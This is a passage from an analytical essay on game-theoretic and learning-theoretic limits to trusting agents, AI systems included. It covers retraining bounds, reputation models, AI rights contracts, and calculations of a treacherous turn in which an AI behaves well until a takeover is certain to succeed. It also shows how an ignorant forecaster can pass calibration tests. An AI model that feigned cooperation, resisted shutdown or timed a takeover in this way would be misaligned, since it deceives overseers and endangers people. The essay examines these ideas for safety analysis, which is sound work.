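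So the very fast convergence that Frick and colleagues found holds for agents who must either cheat noticeably or not at all. If an agent can reduce its effort by small amounts, as in the last row of the first table, more data still helps, but far more slowly.

### Retraining when no single decision matters much

A developer can also use observations to change an AI system directly, without rewarding or punishing it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that continual retraining is enough to correct bad behaviour when the stakes of each decision are low. Stakes are low in this sense if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the damage adds up.

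In the formal version, T is the number of decisions. The latency, k, is the delay before training catches up, so data from decision t can influence decision t+k. The maximum harm per decision, ρ, is the largest difference that one decision can make to expected utility if the system behaves well from then on. The aim is to keep regret, the total shortfall compared with an aligned system, to the order of ρk√T.

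The argument first splits the total shortfall, or regret, into the effects of single decisions. If the system is aligned from decision t onwards in one run and only from decision t+1 onwards in another, the runs differ only by the effect of decision t. Adding up these differences over all t gives the total regret, so the problem reduces to learning to make each decision well.

The √T comes from the theory of online learning, where a learner makes an adjustment of size s after each decision. If s is small, the learner corrects its mistakes slowly, which causes a total loss proportional to 1/s. If s is large, it overreacts to the latest case, which causes a total loss proportional to sT. Setting s to about 1/√T balances the two losses, making each of order √T.

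Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision goes to zero, but this can take a long time. Suppose ρ = 1, k = 100 and the unstated constant in the bound is 1. After 10,000 decisions, the bound is 10,000, which guarantees nothing. After a million decisions, it allows an average shortfall of 10% of ρ per decision, and after 100 million, 1%. The number of decisions needed grows with the square of ρk, so if one decision can do 1,000 times as much harm, the same guarantee takes a million times as many decisions.

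The proof requires the loss, the quantity that training reduces, to be a convex function of the model's parameters. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and Christiano acknowledges that no comparable proof exists for neural networks. The argument for expecting a similar bound is heuristic. If training fails to find the best possible network, that limits aligned and misaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. Christiano also considered the experiments known at the time broadly consistent with such a bound.

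A more serious assumption is that training uses the true utility of each decision, or at least an estimate without systematic error. Low stakes do not correct such an error. Christiano made this assumption to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing disasters. The argument does not cover systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, because their acts could not be undone in time. Christiano also acknowledges that even a low-stakes world could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes, each harmful in a way that people fail to understand.

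### Asking for help when models disagree

A regret bound allows bad behaviour while the system is still learning. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) try to limit that behaviour from the start. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert, and hands over control when its prediction of the demonstrator's action is too uncertain. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could start afresh after each episode, but their setting has no resets, so one mistake can change everything that follows.

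At each step, the learner does the following.

1. It updates the weight of each model of the demonstrator, according to how well the model predicted the demonstrator's past actions.
2. It makes a shortlist. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives.
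4. It acts with those probabilities and, with whatever probability θ remains, asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose one model on the shortlist gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each. The learner takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20%. If both models gave the same probabilities, the learner would never ask for help.

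As long as the true model is on the shortlist, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The probabilities it gives up add to exactly θ, so its deviation from the demonstrator at each step equals its chance of asking for help. A limit on questions is therefore also a limit on deviations. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

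|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true model, meaning its weight before any data. The cube makes this weaker than a limit on the number of questions. If θ falls like 1/√t, the sum of θ³ is finite, but the learner still asks about 2√T questions in T steps. The share of steps on which it asks does go to zero.

The bound depends heavily on w, the prior weight of the true model. The true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be much smaller than w. Setting α to w/100 makes that probability at least 99%, but the bound then grows like 1/w⁴, so halving w makes it 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and suggest a partial remedy: having the demonstrator act for the first stretch. If many of the wrong models make different predictions early on, the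 true model's weight rises quickly.

The learner can do much better than the bound guarantees. In a toy example, it sends restaurant requests for three fussy clients of a travel agency and chooses among 531,441 models of the employee it imitates. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. With equal prior weights, the formula limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That sum can't exceed the expected number of questions, so the guarantee is far too loose to explain the good result.

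The guarantee against disasters is similarly loose. Cohen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently unlikely event under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the learner, provided the world reacts to an action the same way whoever takes it. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with half the weight, and α is 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, their formula limits the learner's probability of causing an event to below 100% only if the demonstrator would cause it with a probability below about 10⁻²¹⁴². The guarantee is useful mainly for things the demonstrator would never do. The learner doesn't do those either while the true model is on the shortlist, because that model gives them a probability of zero.

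All these results assume that the true model is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model will always differ somewhat from the real demonstrator. If every candidate wrongly gives a harmful action a high probability, their predictions match, so the learner acts without asking.

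## The case that a long future makes honesty pay

The grim trigger example showed that a long future can make cheating unprofitable in one game with one pair of strategies. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew a version of it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved it for players who discount the future and make only threats they would carry out.

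### What the folk theorem proves

In the theorem, a pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond as well as they can. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less than that.

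In the two-player version of the theorem, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff can arise in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. The theorem assumes that the game has no last round, that players see each other's past actions, and that they can coordinate on a public random event such as a coin toss.

1. Both players follow the agreed plan.
2. If either deviates, each holds the other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds.
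3. They then return to the plan.
4. If anyone deviates during the punishment, it starts again.

In the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating, because a player who cheats gains 1 now and loses a discounted 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 over the next two rounds.

Restarting the punishment solves a problem with earlier proofs, in which anyone who failed to punish faced a still longer punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the culprit, so each threat must be backed by a harsher one. These threats cannot keep growing, because players who discount the future care little about the distant part of a long punishment.

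With three or more players, the group must also be able to reward those who carry out a punishment, so the players' payoffs must be able to vary separately (the full-dimensionality condition). Suppose three players each pick one of two options, and each earns 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. The minimax payoff is 0, but no equilibrium with credible threats gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. Their payoffs are always identical, so they cannot punish one player while rewarding the others.

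*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the result to players who see only a shared, noisy signal of what everyone did. Besides full dimensionality, it makes two assumptions about the signal. Each of a player's actions must produce a pattern of signals that no mixture of the player's other actions could imitate. For each pair of players, there must also be some way of playing in which the signals distinguish one player's deviations from the other's.

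The second assumption fails if two partners see only whether their shop had a good or a bad day. A bad day suggests that someone idled but not who, so they can only punish both. Punishing both when neither idled wastes value, as the false alarms did in the earlier example. If the signals point to one partner, the other can receive what that partner loses, so little value is wasted. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, later worked out which payoffs patient players can reach when full dimensionality fails.

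These theorems show that honesty is possible, but they also show that many other outcomes are. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players could repeat a cycle in which both cooperate for three rounds and A defects against a cooperating B in the fourth. A then averages 2.25 per round and B averages 1.5. B accepts being cheated every fourth round because refusing would trigger permanent defection, which yields only 1 per round. With that threat, the arrangement is stable for any δ above about 0.78. Patient enough players can sustain either this arrangement or full cooperation, so the folk theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other.

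### How a small doubt can select an outcome

Uncertainty about the agent's type can narrow the possibilities. Two 1982 papers developed this idea: *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both study a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns. When a competitor enters, the store can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

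If everyone knows that the store is an ordinary profit-seeker, it never fights. A price war in the last town would deter nobody, so the store won't fight there. A price war in the town before it would then deter nobody either, and so on back to the first town. The same reasoning rules out cooperation when players know which round is last. But suppose there is a small chance that the store always fights. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because giving in once would reveal that it is ordinary and invite competitors into every remaining town.

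Even a small doubt about whether the store is ordinary can keep competitors out of most towns. Suppose a competitor would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose in a price war. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, with n towns left, the competitor stays out if the probability that the store is the fighting type is above (1/2)ⁿ. For n = 7 that threshold is about 0.8%, so a 1% chance that the store is the fighting type keeps competitors out as long as at least seven towns remain. In a chain of 100 towns, the first 94 competitors stay out, and the ordinary store's bluff is at risk only in the last six.

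Here the reputation is for aggression, but doubt about a different type would support different behaviour. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long two-player game with a known end, a suitable "crazy" type, however improbable, can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows. A small doubt therefore favours honesty only if people think the agent might be honest by nature, and not, say, honest three times in four.

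In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine made equilibrium selection depend much less on which odd types are assumed possible. They consider one patient agent who meets a series of short-lived partners, each of whom sees the record but cares only about their own round. Even if many odd types are possible, as long as one of them always plays the action the agent would most like to commit to, a patient agent can secure nearly the payoff from that commitment.

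### Counting the distrustful customers

Suppose a firm serves one customer a day, and everyone can see how it treated all earlier customers. Each customer trusts the firm only if they think it is at least 50% likely to treat them honestly. At the start, customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is honest by nature and a 99% chance that it does whatever is most profitable.

Let μ be the current probability that the firm is the honest type, and q the probability of honest treatment today, including the chance that an opportunistic firm behaves well. If the customer sees honest treatment, Bayes' rule raises μ to μ/q. A customer who distrusts the firm has q below 1/2, so seeing honesty more than doubles μ. If μ starts at 1%, six such customers raise it above 64%. Since q is never below μ, the next customer must trust the firm, and so must everyone after that while the firm stays honest.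 Trusting customers who come in between don't lower μ if they see honesty.

An opportunistic firm that imitates the honest type will therefore meet at most six distrustful customers, whatever equilibrium the customers believe they are in. Suppose the firm earns 1 from treating a trusting customer honestly and loses 1 on honest effort for a distrustful one. In the worst case, the distrustful customers all come first, so if there are k of them, the firm's average discounted payoff is at least 2δᵏ − 1.

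| Initial chance of the honest type | Most distrustful customers | Guarantee at δ = 0.9 | at δ = 0.99 | at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 9 | none | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001% | 19 | none | 0.65 | 0.96 |

"None" means that the formula gives less than 0, and the firm could get 0 by never making an effort. Making the honest type ten thousand times less likely only about triples the number of distrustful customers, but an impatient firm may not find even six of them worth the cost. The argument also holds only if distrustful customers observe honest conduct. If they stay away, the firm has no chance to show it, which is one way reputation can become harmful.

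The guarantee covers the firm's payoff but doesn't ensure that the firm is honest. It rules out equilibria in which customers never trust a patient firm, but the firm might earn even more from a reputation for being only as honest as customers require. Suppose that in each round honesty pays 1 and cheating a trusting customer pays 2. A reputation for being honest 51% of the time would keep customers just willing to trust the firm, and it would pay about 1.49 per round. Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) covers types that randomize in this way, as well as noisy signals.

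Noise also makes learning slower. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, restate a standard bound on how often customers' forecasts are wrong. If the agent always imitates a type with initial probability μ, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast probability of some public signal is off by more than η is below 2 ln(1/μ)/η². For μ = 1% and η = 0.1, the bound is about 920 rounds, compared with six customers when conduct is visible. At δ = 0.999, the first 920 rounds carry about 60% of the agent's total payoff. Because the bound is finite, these rounds stop mattering as δ approaches 1, but the agent must be far more patient than when conduct is visible.

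### When outsiders see the act but not the reason

Good forecasts of an agent's actions may not be enough, because honesty often means choosing the action that fits the circumstances. Luo and Wolitzky study agents whose past actions are public but whose reasons are not. One of their examples is the chef of a seafood restaurant. The day's catch is good half the time, and only the chef knows when. Customers want to eat there only if the fish is good and the chef cooks it carefully. They know how often the chef took care in the past, but not how good the fish was on those days.

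The chef would like a reputation for taking care exactly when the catch is good. A customer gains 2 from good fish cooked carefully and loses 1 otherwise, so customers gain 0.5 on average if the chef does this. But they can see from the record only that the chef takes care half the time. A chef who decided by coin toss each morning whether to take care would have the same record, and customers would then lose 0.25 on average. The earlier guarantee is useless here because it allows for customers drawing the worst conclusion consistent with the record.

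Whether customers have to fear this depends on which days care costs the chef less. Suppose care costs 1 on good days and 1.5 on bad ones. A chef who takes care on half the days then prefers to do it on the good ones. Customers can work this out, so the record is enough to build trust, and a patient chef can secure 1.5 per round, the full value of the desired reputation. If care instead costs only 0.5 on bad days, an opportunistic chef prefers to take care on those days. Customers who think the chef is probably opportunistic then stay away, and the chef earns close to zero.

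Luo and Wolitzky find the same pattern in deterrence. A country sees a noisy warning of an attack and decides whether to fight. Potential attackers see when it fought but not whether it had a warning. Suppose the warning is right 95% of the time, and fighting lowers the country's payoff by 0.3 after a warning and by 0.8 without one. A patient country can then secure an average payoff of 0.95, because potential attackers infer that it fights in response to attacks. If fighting without a warning lowers its payoff by only 0.2, they expect it to fight on the wrong occasions, so fighting deters nobody. The country's average payoff then falls to about 0.34 when the chance of a commitment type is small.

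In general, the guarantee still holds if the desired policy is the agent's single best way to produce its public record. Luo and Wolitzky call such a policy confound-defeating. This condition is a strict form of the cyclical monotonicity that quotas require. The agent must be worse off if it swaps actions between cases while keeping the totals the same. They also assume that no other commitment type would leave the same record, or at least that such types are unlikely enough compared with the desired type.

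The totals alone give an adviser who wants the same decision whatever the facts no reason to prefer giving a recommendation in the right cases. A small penalty for lying can supply one. If that penalty is smallest when the adviser matches messages to facts in the intended way, a patient adviser can build a reputation even though listeners never learn the facts. The adviser still may not be fully honest, since its ideal policy may be to reveal just enough that listeners will follow the advice.

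### Contracts between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply the idea of a valuable future to conflict between people and AI systems. They consider systems that have their own goals, can plan strategically, and have some chance of escaping human control, but are not certain to win a conflict. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist.

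Salib and Goldstein treat people and AI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutdown and retraining, and attacks by AI include anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative, with people's listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
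| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma that the players can play only once, because a successful attack ends the relationship. A promise not to attack is not credible, since after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. According to Salib and Goldstein, a legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either. It would benefit AI systems at people's expense, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later.

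Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides gain from it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. They conclude that the prospect of endless trade makes peace the better choice for both.

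The calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades required. But with a constant discount factor, even endless trade is worth at most 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough. How demanding this is depends on how often the parties trade. With one trade a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing next year's payoffs about 20% less than today's, but with one trade a year it means almost perfect patience. (Whether AI models value later interactions at all is a separate question.)

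The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000, as if the attack wiped out all its earlier gains from trade. If the attacker could keep those gains, only future trade would deter an attack, and more than 1,667 rounds would always have to remain. Salib and Goldstein do require that the game have no fixed end, but their appendix illustrates the result with only three rounds. Each trade there yields 4 and a successful attack yields 10, so three trades yield 2 more than one attack. But a player who traded twice, kept the 8 and then attacked would get 18.

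Even if trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to keep trading while the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this but argue that cooperation is more likely because it is worth far more. In their model, if trade is worth 5,001, a 0.1% chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking first the better choice. If trade is worth 10,000, that chance would have to exceed 83%. They suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, because giving up some control over systems that people could still dominate would be a sacrifice, and therefore a credible sign of peaceful intentions.

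### If one side stops needing the other

One objection is that trade keeps the peace only while each side needs the other. An AI system that could defeat people with little loss to itself, and do everything they do with fewer resources, would have no reason to continue trading. Salib and Goldstein accept this for sufficiently powerful systems but argue that such systems are much further off than most people think.

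Their main reason is comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays a slower accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers to save its computing power for more valuable work, even if it could do the maintenance better itself. Greater ability can increase the gain from trade by making the AI system's time on its best task more valuable.

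This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI system is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage shows why trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they own.

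Salib and Goldstein rely on the cost of conflict. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. But the terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If the AI side had a 95% chance, it could expect 76% from war and people only 4%. Peace would still be possible, but people could expect to keep no more than 24%.

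The prospect of such a shift can also cause conflict before the shift happens. A known date after which AI systems no longer need people works much like a known last round, because people have a reason to attack while they still can and AI systems have a reason to strike first. An uncertain date weakens the threat but does not remove it. Suppose each round brings a fixed chance that AI systems become independent and people's gains from trade end. Even without other discounting, people gain more from trading than from a successful attack only if that chance is below 0.06% per round. With one trade a day, the expected wait for independence must exceed about four and a half years.

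Salib and Goldstein propose slowing or offsetting the shift. The law could make AI systems' rights conditional on duties, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight, not investing in weapons or political influence, and disclosing how they use computing power. A system with property and contracts has something to lose, so fines and trading bans could deter it. People could also invest in defences, including a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, which would harm AI systems much more than people. In their model, such AI systems would attack if they had no rights, so granting rights can at worst delay the conflict. They acknowledge that a delayed conflict could be worse, because an AI system might use its rights to become strong enough to win.

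## The case that a strategic agent defeats these limits

An AI system that trades peacefully until it can win a conflict has a record of only peaceful trade until the day it attacks. Sceptics think this case shows a general weakness in limit arguments. Limit theorems often assume that the agent's behaviour stays fixed as the data grow. In Frick and colleagues' model, for example, the agent chooses only once, before the signals accumulate. A strategic agent that knows how the principal will judge it can behave well wherever the principal is collecting evidence and badly elsewhere.

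The fast convergence that Frick and colleagues found requires a dishonest agent's signals to differ from an honest agent's. While a strategic agent waits for a good opportunity to cheat, its signals are identical to an honest agent's, so more data doesn't help the principal tell which kind it has. A principal who starts out 50% sure that the agent is honest will still be 50% sure after ten million such tasks.

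The objection applies less to Radner's review strategies and the folk theorem, which already let the agent choose its conduct with full knowledge of the rules. But both assume that every round is the same game with the same stakes, which limits the gain from cheating once. A patient enough agent has more to lose than it could gain. If the agent can wait for an unusually valuable round, its gain from cheating may not be limited in this way.

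### Waiting for a better chance

Suppose honest dealing is worth 1 per period to an agent with discount factor δ = 0.99, and that one betrayal ends all future business. The periods after this one are worth 0.99/(1−0.99) = 99, so staying honest is worth 100 in total. The agent won't cheat for a gain of 90 but will for a gain of 150. The length of its record doesn't affect this choice, which is the same after ten honest periods as after ten thousand. A long record may even create the opportunity for the larger gain, because people entrust more to an agent that has never let them down.

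The prospect of a large gain also makes the agent more honest in the meantime. Suppose there is a 1% probability in each period that a chance worth 150 will come up. An agent that plans to take it values its position at

V = 0.01 × 150 + 0.99 × (1 + 0.99V), so V ≈ 125.

This agent refuses a chance to cheat worth 110 because it is waiting for a better one. It would have accepted if it had expected only honest dealing afterward. A principal who tests it with a temptation of that size will therefore see it pass.

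The best-known version of this argument for AI is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI system whose aims conflict with its developers' has a reason to cooperate, since they would otherwise change it or shut it down. A more capable system understands this better and so behaves better. In test after test, the developers therefore see smarter systems behave more safely. Once a system is strong enough that the developers can't stop it, that reason to cooperate disappears, and the trend reverses without warning.

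How long such a system would wait depends on how it expects its chance of success to change. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1,000 to it, a failed one is worth nothing, cooperation is worth 1 per period, and it discounts the future by 1% per period. If its chance of success never changed, it would attack whenever that chance was above 10%. Now suppose the chance rises by one percentage point per period. At 50%, attacking is worth 500, but waiting one more period is worth 1 + 0.99 × 510, or about 506. Waiting is better at every chance below 100%, so the system attacks only when it is certain to succeed, and the developers never see a failed attempt.

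If there is also a 5% risk in each period that the developers replace the system, leaving it with nothing, it attacks when its chance of success reaches 18%. More than four in five such attacks fail visibly. A treacherous turn can therefore come without any earlier warning only if the system expects to survive, with its aims intact, until its chances are good.

### An enemy who tells the truth

Economists had modelled the same strategy decades earlier. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), a decision-maker must choose whether to trust an adviser, who may be a friend with the same aims or an enemy with opposite ones, and can judge the adviser only by what they do. The importance of the decision varies at random from period to period, and the decision-maker later finds out whether the advice was true. An enemy gains trust by telling the truth when little is at stake and uses it up by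 lying when a lot is at stake. Partnerships last "until someone cashes in", as Salonen and Wiberg (1987) summarize the logic in *Reputation Pays*.

The decision-maker in such a model understands all this, which limits how far an enemy can deceive them. In a version with two decisions, the adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy. Before each decision, the adviser reports which of two equally likely states holds. The decision-maker then assigns each state a probability and loses the square of the error, and an enemy gains whatever the decision-maker loses. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth before the first decision just often enough to make lying then and waiting to lie before the second equally attractive.

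| Weight of the second decision | Chance that an enemy starts with the truth | Chance that the adviser is a friend, after a true first report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 63% | 61% |
| 20 | 85% | 54% |

When the second decision matters more, enemies tell the truth more often in the first, so a true report is weaker evidence of good intent. A decision-maker who knows the enemy's incentives is not fooled on average, but has little evidence of the adviser's intent when the important decision arrives. A single lie exposes an enemy in this model, but if advisers can also be honestly mistaken, as in later work by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, a false report no longer proves bad intent.

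### Raising the stakes slowly

A principal who controls the stakes can make waiting unattractive. In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) study a principal who chooses how much to entrust to an agent in each period, from 0 to 1. At level α, cooperation gives each side a payoff of α. If the agent betrays the principal, the agent gains αx, the principal is harmed by an amount that also grows with α, and the relationship ends. With δ = 0.99, an agent with x above 100 will betray the principal sooner or later, like the agent above who takes the chance worth 150.

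Such an agent betrays early only if the level rises slowly. An agent with x = 150 gets 150α by betraying now. By waiting one period for a level of α′, it gets α + 0.99 × 150α′. Waiting doesn't pay if

α′/α ≤ 149/148.5 ≈ 1.0034.

The principal can therefore raise the level by about a third of a percent per period, so going from 1% to full trust takes about 1,370 periods. For an agent with x = 1,000, it takes about 510, because a betrayal worth that much is harder to postpone. Agents who are only just untrustworthy take the longest to expose, and one with x = 101 takes about 46,000 periods.

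Hua and Watson show that in their model, the relationship starts small and grows to full trust, whatever the mix of good and bad agents. This result requires that a small betrayal bring the agent a proportionate gain. That holds for an employee who might steal, but it fits Bostrom's scenario poorly because a small part of a takeover may be worth nothing to the system. The stakes in his scenario also rise with the system's abilities, and its developers may not be able to limit that growth to a third of a percent per period.

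### Passing a test without knowing anything

An agent that knows how the principal will judge it may not need to wait. The clearest results concern forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The calibration score is the squared gap between each day's forecast and the share of days with that same forecast on which it rained, averaged over all days.

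Calibration is a weak standard. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) illustrates this with weather that alternates between dry and wet. The table adds the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes how the Brier score splits into the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecasts sort the days into dry and wet.

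| Forecast | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% on dry days, 100% on wet days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% on dry days, 90% on wet days | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

Someone who has noticed nothing about the weather gets a perfect calibration score, which is better than the score of someone who has noticed the pattern but is slightly too cautious.

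Saying 50% every day works only if it happens to rain half the time. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives an example of a strategy that works whatever the weather. In the example, the principal compares only the average forecast with the overall share of wet days. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, they say 100% whenever their forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The sum of the forecasts then never differs from the number of wet days by more than a half. After 1,000 days, the average forecast is off by 0.05 percentage points.

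Calibration is harder to fake because the frequency of rain has to match each forecast separately. If a forecaster doesn't randomise, an adversary who controls the weather can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so the calibration score never falls below 0.25. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who randomises can get the score as close to zero as they like in the long run, for any sequence of weather, without knowing anything about the weather.

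One proof treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to keep the calibration score low and Nature tries to raise it.

1. Suppose Nature has to announce its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to the nearest 10%, say. Over a long run, these forecasts are calibrated apart from the rounding.
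2. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every plan that Nature could announce.
3. By the minimax theorem, in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who can randomise does as well by committing to the right odds in advance as by replying to the opponent's announced odds.
4. So there is one randomised way of forecasting that works against every plan, and the forecaster can use it without knowing which plan Nature has chosen.

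Rock, paper, scissors has the same structure. A player who knows the opponent's odds of playing each move can at least break even on average. The theorem implies that some fixed odds let a player break even on average against any opponent, and those odds are one third for each move.

### Why better tests of the same kind fail too

The argument uses only one fact about calibration, that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the argument therefore works against any test of fixed length that rarely fails a true expert. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that can collect data indefinitely, as long as they judge a forecaster only by the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made. If such a test passes true experts 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever the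 outcomes. Their result covers tests that reject in finite time, and Shmaya (2008) removed that restriction.

Heavier penalties don't help separate experts from ignorant forecasters. Suppose a principal pays a forecaster a fee of 10 and imposes a penalty of 100 if the test rejects the forecasts. A true expert faces an expected penalty of at most 5 and accepts the contract. An ignorant forecaster who prepares for the worst case faces an expected penalty only slightly above 5, so they accept too. Raising the penalty to 250 may drive both away.

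These theorems apply when the principal assumes nothing about how the data arise and cannot mark any single forecast right or wrong, because a forecast such as a 30% chance of rain is consistent with either outcome. They don't show that an ignorant model could pass a mathematics test marked against a correct answer key.

Calibrated forecasts have some value to the principal even when the forecaster is ignorant. Foster and Hart prove that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run, meaning that no other way of turning those forecasts into actions would have done noticeably better. But this compares only strategies that rely on the forecasts alone. If it rains every other day and the forecast is always 50%, a person who follows it has no regret in this sense but still makes the wrong decision about an umbrella half the time.

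### What it takes to catch an ignorant expert

The impossibility result assumes that the forecaster knows the test. Choosing a test at random doesn't change much if the forecaster knows the odds, because they can prepare for the mixture as they would for a single test. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that no forecaster can prepare for every possible test at once. Keeping the test secret can therefore help, provided the agent cannot guess how the principal chooses tests or recognise a test when it comes.

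The principal can also require a complete theory from the expert at the start, with a forecast for every possible history, instead of only a daily forecast. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes such a test. The tester fixes an infinite list of sequences in advance. For each one, she groups all the other sequences that share its opening stretch, which she makes long enough that the expert's theory gives the group a very small probability, such as 1/64 for the first group, 1/128 for the second and so on. Together, the groups have a probability of at most 1/32. The full test repeats this with ever smaller groups and rejects the theory only if the actual sequence falls into a group every time, which has probability zero if the theory is true.

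No matter how an ignorant expert randomises, there are sequences on which this test rejects them with certainty. The tester has to know what the theory predicts for histories that never occur, because those predictions determine how long each stretch must be. She could get these predictions by running a forecaster's program on invented histories, but not from someone who only announces a probability each day.

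This guarantee does not imply that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, and Olszewski and Sandroni say explicitly that they don't claim this. The sequences that expose an ignorant expert form a large set in the topological sense, but such a set can have probability zero. For example, the sequences in which the share of wet days keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100% are a large set in this sense, yet fair coin flips almost surely never produce one. For any finite list of ways the data might arise, an ignorant expert can still arrange to pass almost surely under all of them. Foster and Vohra add that a test that must reject in finite time can take extremely long to do so.

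A tester with some knowledge of the subject can do better. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues that allows only theories under which a forecaster can learn from data and eventually has little left to learn. The expert must name a date by which they will be able to make sharp predictions about long-run frequencies. True experts pass and ignorant forecasters cannot, as long as the data follow one of the permitted theories. Otherwise, the test may reject a correct theory.

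Limits on computing power can also protect the principal. The minimax argument proves that a winning set of odds exists, but finding it may be impractical. With forecasts in steps of 10%, a forecaster has 11^1023 possible plans for ten days. Simple procedures can pass calibration tests, but Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a test that is quick to run and very hard to fake. It treats the data as a number followed by a list of its factors, and fails any forecaster who did not give correct factors a high probability when they appeared. Someone who knows how the data arise can pass, but an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers efficiently. This protection requires a problem that is easy for the tester to check and too hard for the agent to solve, so it weakens as the agent's computing power grows.

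Rival experts can be compared without a complete theory or a hard computing problem. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose it rains every other day. One expert correctly forecasts 0% and 100% in turn, and another says 50% every day. Each is calibrated when checked alone. But it always rains on the days when the first says 100% and the second says 50%, so the second fails. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) summarizes their result that a true expert is certain to pass whatever the rivals do, while an ignorant one facing a true expert can pass only for a topologically small set of ways the data might arise.

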